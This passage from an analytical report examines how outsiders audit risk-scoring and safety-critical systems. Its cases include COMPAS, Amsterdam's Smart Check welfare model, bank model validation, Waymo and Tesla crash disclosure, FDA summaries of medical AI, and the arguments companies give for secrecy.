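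ProPublica's reoffending rates were also too high. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had required a full two years of follow-up after scoring for people who were not rearrested, but not for people who were. Correcting this lowered the overall reoffending rate from 45% to 36%. It hardly changed the false positive and false negative rates, because the first is calculated only from people who did not reoffend and the second only from people who did. ProPublica's main finding therefore still held, and Barenstein could check it because ProPublica had published its data.

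Northpointe told ProPublica which kinds of factors the formula used, such as education and employment, but kept the calculations secret. Outsiders could still measure the formula's errors, but they could not establish what caused them. For example, ProPublica assumed in its statistical analysis that the effect of age was linear. If it was not, some of the effect ProPublica attributed to race may be due to age.

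### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam tried to deal with such problems before using a score. It began designing its model, Smart Check, in 2019, the year a scandal broke over a national algorithm for detecting childcare benefit fraud. Officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) draws on an investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newspaper Trouw and the newsroom Lighthouse Reports to recount what the city did next.

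Smart Check was meant to replace the caseworker who decides which welfare applications go to an investigator. An investigator can demand bank statements and visit an applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted to investigate fewer applications and find errors in a higher share of them.

The model used 15 facts about an applicant, including total assets, past benefits and the number of registered addresses. Its designers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided stand-ins for them such as postal codes. They chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect, and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. This data had two problems. The records could reflect caseworkers' past prejudices, and more than half of the cases had been worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

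Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the original model's results by nationality.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to find who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

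The model treated Dutch applicants worse by the measure in the second row, and non-Dutch applicants worse by every other measure. The base rates differed, as they did in Broward County. The figures imply that 47% of Dutch and 60% of non-Dutch applicants in these data were worth investigating.

The city chose to equalise the third row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This measure is also practical because it requires checking only the flagged applications. But it understates the disparity honest applicants face. By the city's measure, the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants 1.3 times as often as Dutch ones, while among applicants with nothing to find, the ratio was 1.7.

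In 2022, the city ran the model on recent applications, and staff reinvestigated those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The city also compared these results with its caseworkers' record, which few organisations do. The caseworkers had instead wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

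To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data. Suppose that 60 of 100 non-Western applicants and 40 of 100 Western ones were worth investigating. Each of the 60 gets a weight of 0.83, and each of the other 40 non-Western applicants gets a weight of 1.25, so both groups count as 50. The weights are swapped for the Western applicants, with the same result. The training data then contain no link between nationality and risk that the model could learn through its other inputs.

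Reweighting almost removed the difference in how often the model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants. It also widened the gap between the two groups in the share of flags that were wrong, and made the model worse for full-time parents, whom it already wrongly flagged more often than others. A mathematical proof rules out closing every such gap at once when base rates differ, but a more accurate model can narrow several of them together. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes further than the proof when it calls these trade-offs mathematically guaranteed.

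### The live pilot

The corrected model went live between June and August 2023 and screened nearly 1,600 applications. It flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. The bias had also reversed. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others.

The model probably flagged too many people because, as Lighthouse Reports points out, the city had set the threshold too low for a population in which far fewer people were worth investigating than in the training data. A higher threshold would have fixed that, but the low threshold does not explain why the bias reversed. Chance may explain some of the reversal. If the pilot had equal numbers of men and women, a 22% difference would be statistically significant only if the model had wrongly flagged about 300 people or more. Reweighting may also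 have overcorrected, because the pattern it corrected for in old investigations may have been weaker among new applicants.

In November 2023, the city official in charge of social affairs stopped the pilot, although the project manager had wanted another 12 months of testing. The city roughly estimated that the project had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte, which had approved it. The city went back to relying on its caseworkers, although it had measured their bias and not corrected it.

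The pilot served its purpose because it exposed faults that earlier tests had missed, and the city acted on them. However, it cannot show whether the applicants would have been better off with caseworkers. Pulitzer Center says caseworkers reviewed the same applications alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced them, which made a comparison impossible.

The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, persuaded the city to drop age and several other inputs. In March 2022, the council called for an end to the experiment, arguing that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Bias tests could not have resolved this objection, because it was about whether to use a score at all.

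### Access in Amsterdam and Rotterdam

The reporters had used a very different method two years earlier to examine a similar model in Rotterdam. They obtained the model and the data behind it, so they could invent a welfare recipient, change one characteristic at a time and see how the score changed. They found that the model was biased against women, parents and people who were not native Dutch speakers. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. The city later suspended the model.

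Amsterdam immediately gave Lighthouse Reports the code and documents it requested. In earlier investigations, Lighthouse had fought for more than a year to get such material. Privacy law prevented the city from releasing applicants' records, so the reporters designed tests, and the city ran them and returned totals for eight demographic splits. The results covered the training data, the trial on past applications and the live pilot, before and after the correction.

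Outsiders could run any test they thought of on Rotterdam's files, but they could not tell from a model file alone who was wrongly investigated. Amsterdam's totals came from real decisions, though the reporters had to trust the city to calculate them honestly. They saw no sign of manipulation, but the city could not recreate its original split between training and test data, and some new figures differed from those in its own bias report by more than rounding would explain. The overall findings stayed the same. An audit of this kind would be stronger if the city kept a fixed copy of the data and an outsider could watch the tests run.

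Overall results for a group can also hide unfair treatment of smaller groups within it. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain areas. Checking this requires separate results for each combination of characteristics, and the groups soon become too small to measure.

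### How banks check their models

Banks have long had a formal process for testing models, including those that decide who gets a loan. For 15 years, the main US guidance was *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The guidance centers on "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people who understand the model, have no stake in its approval and have enough authority to force changes.

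These reviewers, or validators, first examine the model's design, data and assumptions. Once the model is in use, they check that its inputs are still accurate and compare its output with that of other models. They also compare its predictions with outcomes from a period that was not used to build the model. Suppose a model predicts that 2% of 10,000 borrowers will default. If defaults are independent, the number should fall between about 173 and 227 in 95% of cases, so 260 defaults would need an explanation. A recession may be the cause, since defaults then rise together and the true range is much wider. This comparison covers only people who received loans.

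Under the 2011 guidance, banks were also expected to track overrides, the cases where staff reverse a model's output. If overrides are frequent or consistently improve the results, the model probably needs revision. Tracking them also shows the bank whether its staff's judgement is better than the model's.

On 17 April 2026, the US Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation jointly replaced this guidance with *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

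| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Review | At least once a year for each model | Frequency depends on the model and its use |
| Independence | Validators generally take no part in developing or using the model | Challengers need "sufficient independence"; rigour matters more than the organisation chart |
| Model risk | Harmful consequences of wrong or misused output, including damage to reputation | Harmful financial consequences |
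| Banks covered | All, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |

The new guidance keeps effective challenge, validation and monitoring. It describes an inventory of models as common industry practice. An inventory lets a bank see when several models rely on the same assumption. Banks should validate the models they buy, even if the seller withholds the code. The guidance is not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act on legal violations or unsafe practices. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

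The new guidance still covers ordinary credit models, including those that use machine learning, but not generative AI or AI agents. The OCC (2026) covered these in a separate framework for its examiners on 4 November, under the name "Super Intelligence". The framework creates no new requirements for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

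Banks validate their models more regularly than courts or welfare offices do, and their validators can see the code and data. But the validation is mainly meant to protect the bank. A bank may lose very little money if its model leads it to wrongly refuse loans to many creditworthy people in one neighbourhood. Fair-lending law covers some of that harm, but a validator who looks only for financial losses could miss it.

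### The case against predicting people's futures

Some researchers think better audits cannot fix many of these systems. Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan argue this in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023). They define "predictive optimization" systems as those that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then decide how to treat that person based on the prediction. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, chose eight consequential systems, including COMPAS, and found that the same objections applied to all eight.

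Several of the objections concern accuracy, including distribution shift and targets that are poor proxies for what matters. Many social outcomes are also hard to predict by any method. In a 2020 study by Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 160 teams used thousands of facts about families to predict outcomes such as a child's school grades. The best models did only slightly better than a simple formula with four inputs.

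An accurate prediction may still lead to a bad decision. A court may jail defendants who are predicted to miss a hearing, when a reminder would have been enough. Fishbane, Ouss and Shah reported in 2020 that text messages reduced missed court dates in New York by about a fifth, without scoring defendants. Wang and colleagues add that people change their behaviour to suit a score, that technical corrections do not fix unequal errors between groups, and that a proper right of appeal uses up much of the money that automation saves. They conclude that developers should have to show such a system is legitimate before anyone uses it.

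The argument applies only partly to Smart Check. An application is already correct or incorrect when the model scores it, and an investigator can find out which. The limits on predicting the future therefore matter less than they do in predicting reoffending, but the objections about biased records and appeals apply in full.

The main reply to criticism of risk scores is that decisions still have to be made without them, and human judgement should face the same tests. Jiahao Chen, a consultant who audits algorithms, asked the Amsterdam reporters why people hold AI to a higher standard than human officials. *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) compared COMPAS with the predictions of people recruited online, who read short descriptions of Broward County defendants. The majority verdicts of groups of 20 were right 67% of the time, compared with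 65% for COMPAS. Even without knowing defendants' race, the groups had a false positive rate of 37% for Black defendants and 27% for White ones. The participants were not judges, but the results suggest that the racial disparity would persist if the score were removed.

Dressel and Farid also found that a formula using only age and number of past convictions was as accurate as COMPAS. This weakens the case for a secret formula, regardless of how well human judges perform. An even-handed test would also compare a score with alternatives other than the existing human process. In Amsterdam, de Zwart suggested using an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. An error would then lead to an unnecessary letter instead of an investigation.

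### What outside assurance needs

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, propose a standard procedure for outside examiners. They distinguish an audit, which usually checks a finished system's results, from assurance, which also examines how the organisation built it and can begin before any model exists. They set five requirements. The procedure should:

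- examine both the process and the results
- cover every stage and everyone involved, including the people affected
- give clear instructions
- recommend specific improvements
- have evidence that it works

The prototype begins with a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage. The examiner interviews those people with a prepared list of questions, collects data, code and documents, and grades each part of the work on a four-step scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". A final report gives the whole system one of four grades. The lowest is "inadequate access to perform the evaluation", so an organisation cannot withhold its files and then present the absence of findings as a good result.

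The researchers tried the procedure on a private company's tool for tagging documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They interviewed 11 people and learned things that no accuracy test would have revealed. Managers had pushed for the tagging tool partly to show that they were doing something with AI, and one of its designers described "building something that no one was asking for". Staff who used the housing tool could not find out how it affected the people it was meant to help. Several team members had left both projects, taking knowledge with them, which is a good reason to start assurance early.

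A careful audit can miss the main problem if its scope is too narrow. Amsterdam tested and corrected for bias by nationality but did not test for bias against parents, which Lighthouse Reports found. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. These audits compare selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, but they do not have to test whether the tool selects people who do the job well.

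Another weakness is that auditors who want further work from a client have a reason to be agreeable. Deloitte worked for the city whose project it approved, and TÜV SÜD audits Waymo at Waymo's invitation. That does not make their conclusions wrong. Kim and colleagues favour outside examiners because they are more likely to be impartial, but their procedure leaves open who should pay them. PwC, an accounting firm that sells assurance, sponsors their research centre. One of the six experts they consulted could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with volunteering for such an examination. Regulators could overcome that reluctance by requiring assurance for high-risk systems and choosing the examiner themselves.

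Access remains the hardest requirement to meet, even for examiners an organisation has invited. In both trials, Kim and colleagues relied on interviews and did not collect the systems' data, performance results or documentation. They could therefore test their questions about how people had built the systems, but not their method for grading how well the systems worked.

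## How much of the evidence is public

Even examiners an organisation has invited may not get its data, and the public usually gets less. An outsider might see four kinds of evidence. The method is how an organisation tests its system and decides whether it is good enough. The results come from those tests and from the system's use. The raw data are the individual records behind the results, such as crash reports, which let someone else redo the analysis. An independent verdict is a conclusion from someone who neither built nor sells the system.

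### What Waymo publishes

Waymo publishes more than any other driverless-car company. Its papers explain its twelve release criteria, its collision tests and how it builds a safety case. It reports its driverless mileage by city and lets anyone download the list of crashes behind its comparison with human drivers. Outsiders can therefore recount the crashes or use a different human benchmark, but they cannot check the mileage.

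The company has not published its full safety case, its targets for the twelve criteria, or most of its simulation results. It also has not published how often its cars encounter a stopped school bus, the figure needed to judge its December 2025 recall.

### The TÜV SÜD audit

In November 2025, Waymo announced that TÜV SÜD had audited two of its programmes over several months. The first audit covered how Waymo writes and manages its safety case. According to Waymo, the auditors read its policies, including those on how staff formulate claims and find evidence for them, and interviewed employees to check that they follow these policies. The auditors concluded that the process follows a best practice from AVSC, an industry consortium, for assessing safety cases, and meets ISO 15026-2, an international standard for their structure and contents.

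The second audit covered remote assistance. TÜV SÜD reviewed the training of remote staff and watched them work for several days. It found that Waymo's policies and practices follow another AVSC document, on the situations in which a car may request remote help.

Both audits examined whether Waymo follows good procedures, but neither judged whether the cars are safe enough. Checking procedures is useful because a careless process can produce a convincing document. However, a safety case with the right structure can still include a wrong assumption, and a well-trained remote team can still be too small. The backlog of requests during the San Francisco power failure, about a month after the announcement, does not contradict the remote assistance audit, because AVSC's document describes uses of remote assistance and does not test how the centre copes with a surge.

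Waymo's announcement does not include TÜV SÜD's report or mention any plan to release it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many claims the auditors sampled, or whether they found faults that Waymo had to correct.

### Missing mileage and blacked-out crash reports

The United States has no national requirement to report driverless mileage. Teoh and colleagues found that operators other than Waymo release little or no mileage data, so their crash rates cannot be calculated from their crash reports. Tesla, for example, had reported 17 robotaxi crashes by May 2026. That would be 17 crashes per million miles if its robotaxis had driven 1 million miles, but 3.4 if they had driven 5 million.

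Until that month, outsiders also could not read what had happened in those crashes. Tesla was the only company to redact every narrative it filed about its automated driving system, marking them all as confidential business information. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* reports that Tesla then quietly released all 17 narratives. It finds that the system was not at fault in most of the crashes, so the redactions had hidden information that mostly favoured Tesla.

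It had also hidden failures during remote driving, which outsiders had no other way to learn about. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that a remote operator was driving in at least two of the crashes. In one, in July 2025, the employee in the car asked for help, and the remote operator sped up, drove over a kerb and hit a metal fence.

Tesla appears to have kept its robotaxi narratives readable since then. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces one from September 2026. A car in Dallas drove over a pothole at about 29 miles per hour, and a passenger later reported seeking medical care.

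Tesla still redacts most of what it reports about crashes involving its driver-assistance software. Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* matches these reports one by one with news stories about fatal crashes that seemed ordinary at the time. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two US crashes in which Teslas were standing still in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on, but Tesla redacted the reasons the cars had stopped. The Dutch authorities' file on the same technology is also sealed.

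The timing of crash reports matters as well as their content. Reports of the most serious crashes are due within five days, and NHTSA has been investigating why Tesla filed numerous reports several months or more after the crashes. In September, ABC News' *Feds open probe into Musk's steering-wheel-free taxis* (2026) listed that inquiry among several open federal investigations of Tesla.

Tesla publishes its own safety statistics for driver assistance, and two senators asked NHTSA in June 2026 to examine them, according to Claims Journal's *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data* (2026). In their letter, which Senator Markey's office (2026) published, they raise statistical problems and quote former Tesla workers who saw alarming videos while labelling them. The videos are a reason to ask for data, but they can't show how often such events happen.

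The senator's office had earlier asked seven companies about their remote operators. The companies described their staffing and rules, and Waymo disclosed that about half of its remote staff work in the Philippines. None of the seven would say how often their vehicles need help. Without that number, an outsider can't judge how much of a fleet's good record is due to remote operators, or how badly the fleet would perform if it lost its connection to them.

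Baidu tells investors its total driverless distance, which had reached about 140 million kilometres by late 2025. But China has no public file of individual crash reports like the US one, so nobody outside Baidu can repeat the calculation behind the low accident rate it reports.

### How Tesla certified the Cybercab

On 3 September 2026, Tesla began carrying paying passengers in Austin in the Cybercab, a two-seat taxi with no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla had self-certified the car, as US manufacturers do, and told NHTSA that it met every applicable federal standard. NHTSA opened an inquiry the day the service began. According to the agency's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the inquiry covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles and examines the process and technical data behind the certification, including how far Tesla relied on deciding that certain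 standards did not apply.

A week later, NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests to answer under oath. For example, it asked how a car without a foot control could meet the federal brake standard, which requires one. It also asked whether Tesla had fitted temporary controls in order to certify the car. Tesla asked for eight more weeks and got until 30 October. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Tesla's public response is a single sentence stating that the entire file is confidential business information. NHTSA has the answers and can reject a claim of confidentiality, but for now the public has only Tesla's conclusion that the car meets the standards.

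Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, instead petitioned NHTSA for an exemption and received it in July 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*. A petition is slower, but the agency publishes it and invites comments, so outsiders can see the argument before the decision.

The missing pedal may soon be legal anyway, because in June 2026 NHTSA proposed dropping the requirement for vehicles that no human will ever drive. The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, has said that federal standards do not require a steering wheel. These standards concern equipment, so even Tesla's complete file might reveal little about how well the car drives. NHTSA plans to set tests of driving behaviour. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the agency hopes to finish them before President Trump's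 term ends.

### What the law makes public

California publishes more than the federal government does. Since 2014 it has required companies that test driverless cars to report any crash that causes injury or property damage, however slight, and it posts the reports online. New state rules in 2026 replaced the yearly count of disengagements with reports on mileage, system failures and cars that get stuck. A second agency, the Public Utilities Commission, publishes quarterly data on passenger trips. Companies can ask both agencies to withhold parts of what they file.

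The reports that manufacturers must file under the UN regulations go to the authorities, which does not by itself give the public any evidence.

As introduced on 5 February 2026, Bill Sponsor's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) would make a safety case compulsory in the United States for the first time. A manufacturer would need a safety case for each version of its driving system, covering the hardware, the operational design domain, the hazard analyses and the criteria for acceptable performance. It would have to give the safety case to the government on request.

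Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected to this arrangement in testimony on an earlier draft, comparing the safety case to "a quiz that the manufacturers write themselves, grade themselves" and never have to hand in (Brooks, 2026). He is right on the last point, since the introduced text doesn't require companies to submit the document routinely. NHTSA could still demand a safety case and count on one existing, which it can't do now because no federal rule requires companies to have one. But if NHTSA reads a safety case only after something has gone wrong, it can't use it to prevent the first crash.

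The bill would also replace the Standing General Order for driverless vehicles.

| | Standing General Order | SELF DRIVE bill as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for a serious crash | 5 days | 30 days after the crash, or 10 days after the company learns of it if that is later |
| Crashes with only property damage above $1,000 | Monthly reports | No report unless a vehicle needs a tow or an airbag deploys |
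| Mileage | None | Quarterly national totals, ending after five years |
| Reports to states | States may require their own | States may not require crash reports unless their rule is identical |

The mileage reports would help, but national totals are a poor basis for comparison. By Waymo's benchmarks, human drivers would have about 20 injury crashes over 10 million miles in Phoenix and 67 in San Francisco. A fleet with 40 injury crashes over the same distance would look twice as dangerous as human drivers if it had driven only in Phoenix, but 40% safer if it had driven only in San Francisco. The bill would make the data public except where companies could claim business confidentiality, so disputes over redactions would continue. Brooks complained that the current order already allows broad redactions without a reasonable claim of confidentiality. He favoured a rival proposal, the AV Safety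 Data Act, which would also collect data on incidents other than crashes. After the San Francisco power failure, Representative Lori Trahan similarly asked for data on unexpected stoppages and how they affect emergency crews.

The SELF DRIVE bill has not become law. A House subcommittee sent it to the full committee by 12 votes to 11 on 10 February, according to FastDemocracy's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026). Debbie Dingell, the Democrat who co-wrote the draft, withdrew her sponsorship and voted against the bill, as Smart Cities Dive (2026) reports. Members objected to its limits on state powers and to weak data reporting. It was still in committee in August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 7390 (119th) Passage Likelihood* (2026).

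A separate transport bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, includes a safety case for driverless trucks and would write the current crash reporting into law. The vote described in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) was a committee vote of 62 to 2 in May, not a vote of the whole House. That bill had not passed by mid-November either. Rick Larsen, who is likely to lead the committee after the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections, has said he won't start over (Wilson, 2026, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*). Any bill that Congress does not pass by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

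### Public summaries of medical AI

When the FDA clears a medical device, it usually publishes a short summary written by the manufacturer and keeps most of the application confidential. Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues examined the public documents for 692 AI-enabled devices in *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (2024).

| What the public documents contained | Share of 692 devices |
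|---|---|
| Detailed results of performance studies | 46.1% |
| Age of the people studied | 18.4% |
| A prospective study for surveillance after release | 9.0% |
| Race or ethnicity of the people studied | 3.6% |
| A link to a scientific publication on safety and efficacy | 1.9% |

The 9%, about 62 devices, measures disclosure, so some makers of the other 630 may have monitoring plans that the summary leaves out. The FDA does not require such a study for most devices. But a hospital usually can't tell from the public file whether anyone is watching for a decline in performance.

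An earlier survey, *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2021), found similar gaps in the public documents for 130 devices. The documents reported no evaluation at more than one site for 93 devices, and no sample size for 59. A hospital needs to know both the number of sites and the sample size to judge whether a model is likely to work on its own patients.

Disclosure about AI medical devices has improved only slightly. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) scored about 1,000 summaries on 17 items, such as the source of the data and the model's sensitivity. The average score was 3.3, and it rose by less than one point after the FDA and its partners published voluntary principles of good practice in 2021.

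Since January 2025, a US rule has required developers of predictive tools in hospital record systems to tell hospitals how each tool was built and validated. Hospitals can use this information to choose thresholds and plan a silent trial, but the public does not receive it. In December 2025, the government proposed dropping the requirement.

### Government registers and the EU database

Some governments publish lists of the algorithms they use. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened registers in 2020, and the Netherlands opened a national one in December 2022. The United Kingdom has a standard form for public bodies to describe each tool, and made it compulsory for central departments in February 2024. Almost a year later, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 published records.

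An entry typically covers a tool's purpose, its data and the office responsible for it, so it mostly provides information about method. It seldom includes error rates. An entry is mainly useful because it reveals that a score exists, which a claimant, journalist or researcher has to know before filing a records request for the evaluation results.

The European Union's AI Act will create a public database of high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness or eligibility for benefits. Developers will have to enter each system's purpose, inputs and basic logic, and provide instructions for use that state its accuracy. Public bodies that use such a system will also have to register and summarise their assessment of its effects on people's rights. Entries on policing, migration and border control will go into a section that only authorities can read, although mistakes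 in these areas can deprive people of their liberty. These requirements were due to begin in August 2026, but a revised timetable moves them to 2 December 2027. Driverless cars and most medical devices fall under other EU laws and will not appear in the database.

### Bank validations

A bank's validation of its credit model is an internal document. US law also makes examiners' conclusions about it confidential, so the bank is not allowed to publish them even if they are favourable. Customers see only the reasons a lender must give when it refuses them credit, which explain one decision but don't show how accurate the model is.

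Mortgages are a partial exception, because US lenders must publish data on individual applications. In 2021, The Markup, a news organisation, analysed two million of these records and found that lenders were 80% more likely to refuse Black applicants than White applicants with similar finances. Lenders objected that the analysis left out credit scores. The government withholds those scores from the public data to protect applicants' privacy, so outsiders could not test the objection.

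### Comparing what outsiders can see

| System | Method | Results | Raw data | Independent verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's taxis | Criteria without targets, from Favarò and colleagues | Crash rates by city, from Waymo's own updates | Crash reports from NHTSA; mileage from Waymo | Crash rates, by Teoh and colleagues; process only, by TÜV SÜD, according to Waymo |
| Tesla's taxis | Certification file confidential, as Rivers reports | No usable mileage, so no crash rate, by the account of Teoh and colleagues | Crash narratives since May 2026, as Electrek reports | NHTSA inquiry into certification still open |
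| FDA-cleared medical AI | Sample size missing for 59 of 130 devices, in Wu, Wu and colleagues' survey | Detailed for 46%, in Muralidharan and colleagues' review | Patient records not in the summaries that Muralidharan and colleagues reviewed | The FDA's own clearance decision |
| Epic's first sepsis model | Proprietary, as the 2021 Michigan study notes | Accuracy range from Epic, reported by the Michigan researchers | Patient records stay with hospitals, including Michigan's | The Michigan study, with an AUC of 0.63 |
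| COMPAS | Questions known and formula secret, as ProPublica reports | Error rates by race, from Larson and colleagues | Scores and arrests, from ProPublica | Larson and colleagues, with a correction by Barenstein |
| Amsterdam's Smart Check | Code and documents, given to Lighthouse Reports | Errors by group, from Lighthouse Reports | Withheld for privacy, as Lighthouse Reports explains | Lighthouse Reports' investigation |
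| ECMWF's AIFS | Design and training, from Lang and colleagues | Forecast scores, from ECMWF | Forecasts, from ECMWF | Any forecasting centre can compare ECMWF's scores with its own |
| US bank credit models | Internal, under the 2026 federal guidance | Internal, under the same guidance | Mortgage applications only, as The Markup's analysis shows | OCC examiners, in confidence |

People judging whether a system is safe or fair can usually learn more from records of what it did than from a description of how it works. Outsiders were able to evaluate COMPAS in detail without its formula because they had scores and outcomes for individual people. Waymo has described in detail how it makes release decisions, but readers don't have the results they would need to apply that method.

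### Reasons for secrecy and the replies to them

Companies most often cite trade secrets as the reason for withholding safety evidence. In 2022, Waymo sued California's motor vehicle department to stop it from releasing parts of a permit application, including details of how the company's cars handle emergencies. A judge granted a preliminary injunction. Competitors could learn something from such a document, and a company that expected them to read its safety case might write a vaguer one.

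The trade-secrecy argument is much weaker for results. A competitor cannot build a better car from knowing how many miles Waymo drove in Phoenix, and Waymo publishes that figure even though it has the largest US driverless-taxi business to protect. Some of the secrets protected by this argument may also have little value. In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores although the formula was a trade secret, yet that formula proved no more accurate than Dressel and Farid's simple one.

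Agencies that look for fraud worry that people will game a score once they know how it works. Britain's welfare department gave this reason in 2024 for hiding parts of a bias assessment of its fraud-detection model. The assessment, which campaigners obtained through a records request, found disparities by traits including age, disability and nationality, but the published version omitted which groups the model wrongly selected more often. The risk of gaming justifies hiding an exact threshold, since a claimant could adjust a stated income to stay below it, but it is a weak reason to hide error rates by nationality, because claimants can't change their nationality in response.

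A company that knows every test scenario in advance may tune its software to those scenarios and neglect others. To reduce this risk, an assessor can publish the types of scenario and the pass marks but withhold the exact speeds and distances.

Privacy is the best reason for withholding raw data about people. Removing names is often not enough, since a date, a hospital and a rare diagnosis may identify a patient. Privacy justifies controlling access to the data, but outsiders can still have it analysed without seeing it. Amsterdam ran the reporters' tests and gave them the totals. OpenSAFELY, a research platform in England, runs researchers' code on patient records that they never see, and also publishes the code. The same approach would work for crash videos, which show the faces and number plates of people who never agreed to appear in them.

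Lawyers also worry that a safety case could be used against the company that wrote it. A good safety case lists known weaknesses, and after a crash the injured person's lawyer could present that list as proof that the company knew of the danger. To avoid this, companies might stop writing weaknesses down, which would make the document less useful to their own engineers. Keeping the safety case from the public doesn't remove the risk, because a court can order a company to produce its internal records.

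Aviation handles the problem by limiting how people may use certain evidence. The NTSB publishes its accident reports, including its findings on probable cause, but US law bars their use in lawsuits for damages. Pilots and controllers can also report near misses to a system run by NASA, which removes their names and puts the reports in a public database. NASA does not pass the reports to the regulator for punishment, except in cases such as crimes and accidents. A similar system for driverless cars could collect reports of the near misses and failed requests for remote help that companies now keep to themselves. Its protection would need a limit, so that a company could not shield a known defect from a lawsuit simply by reporting it.
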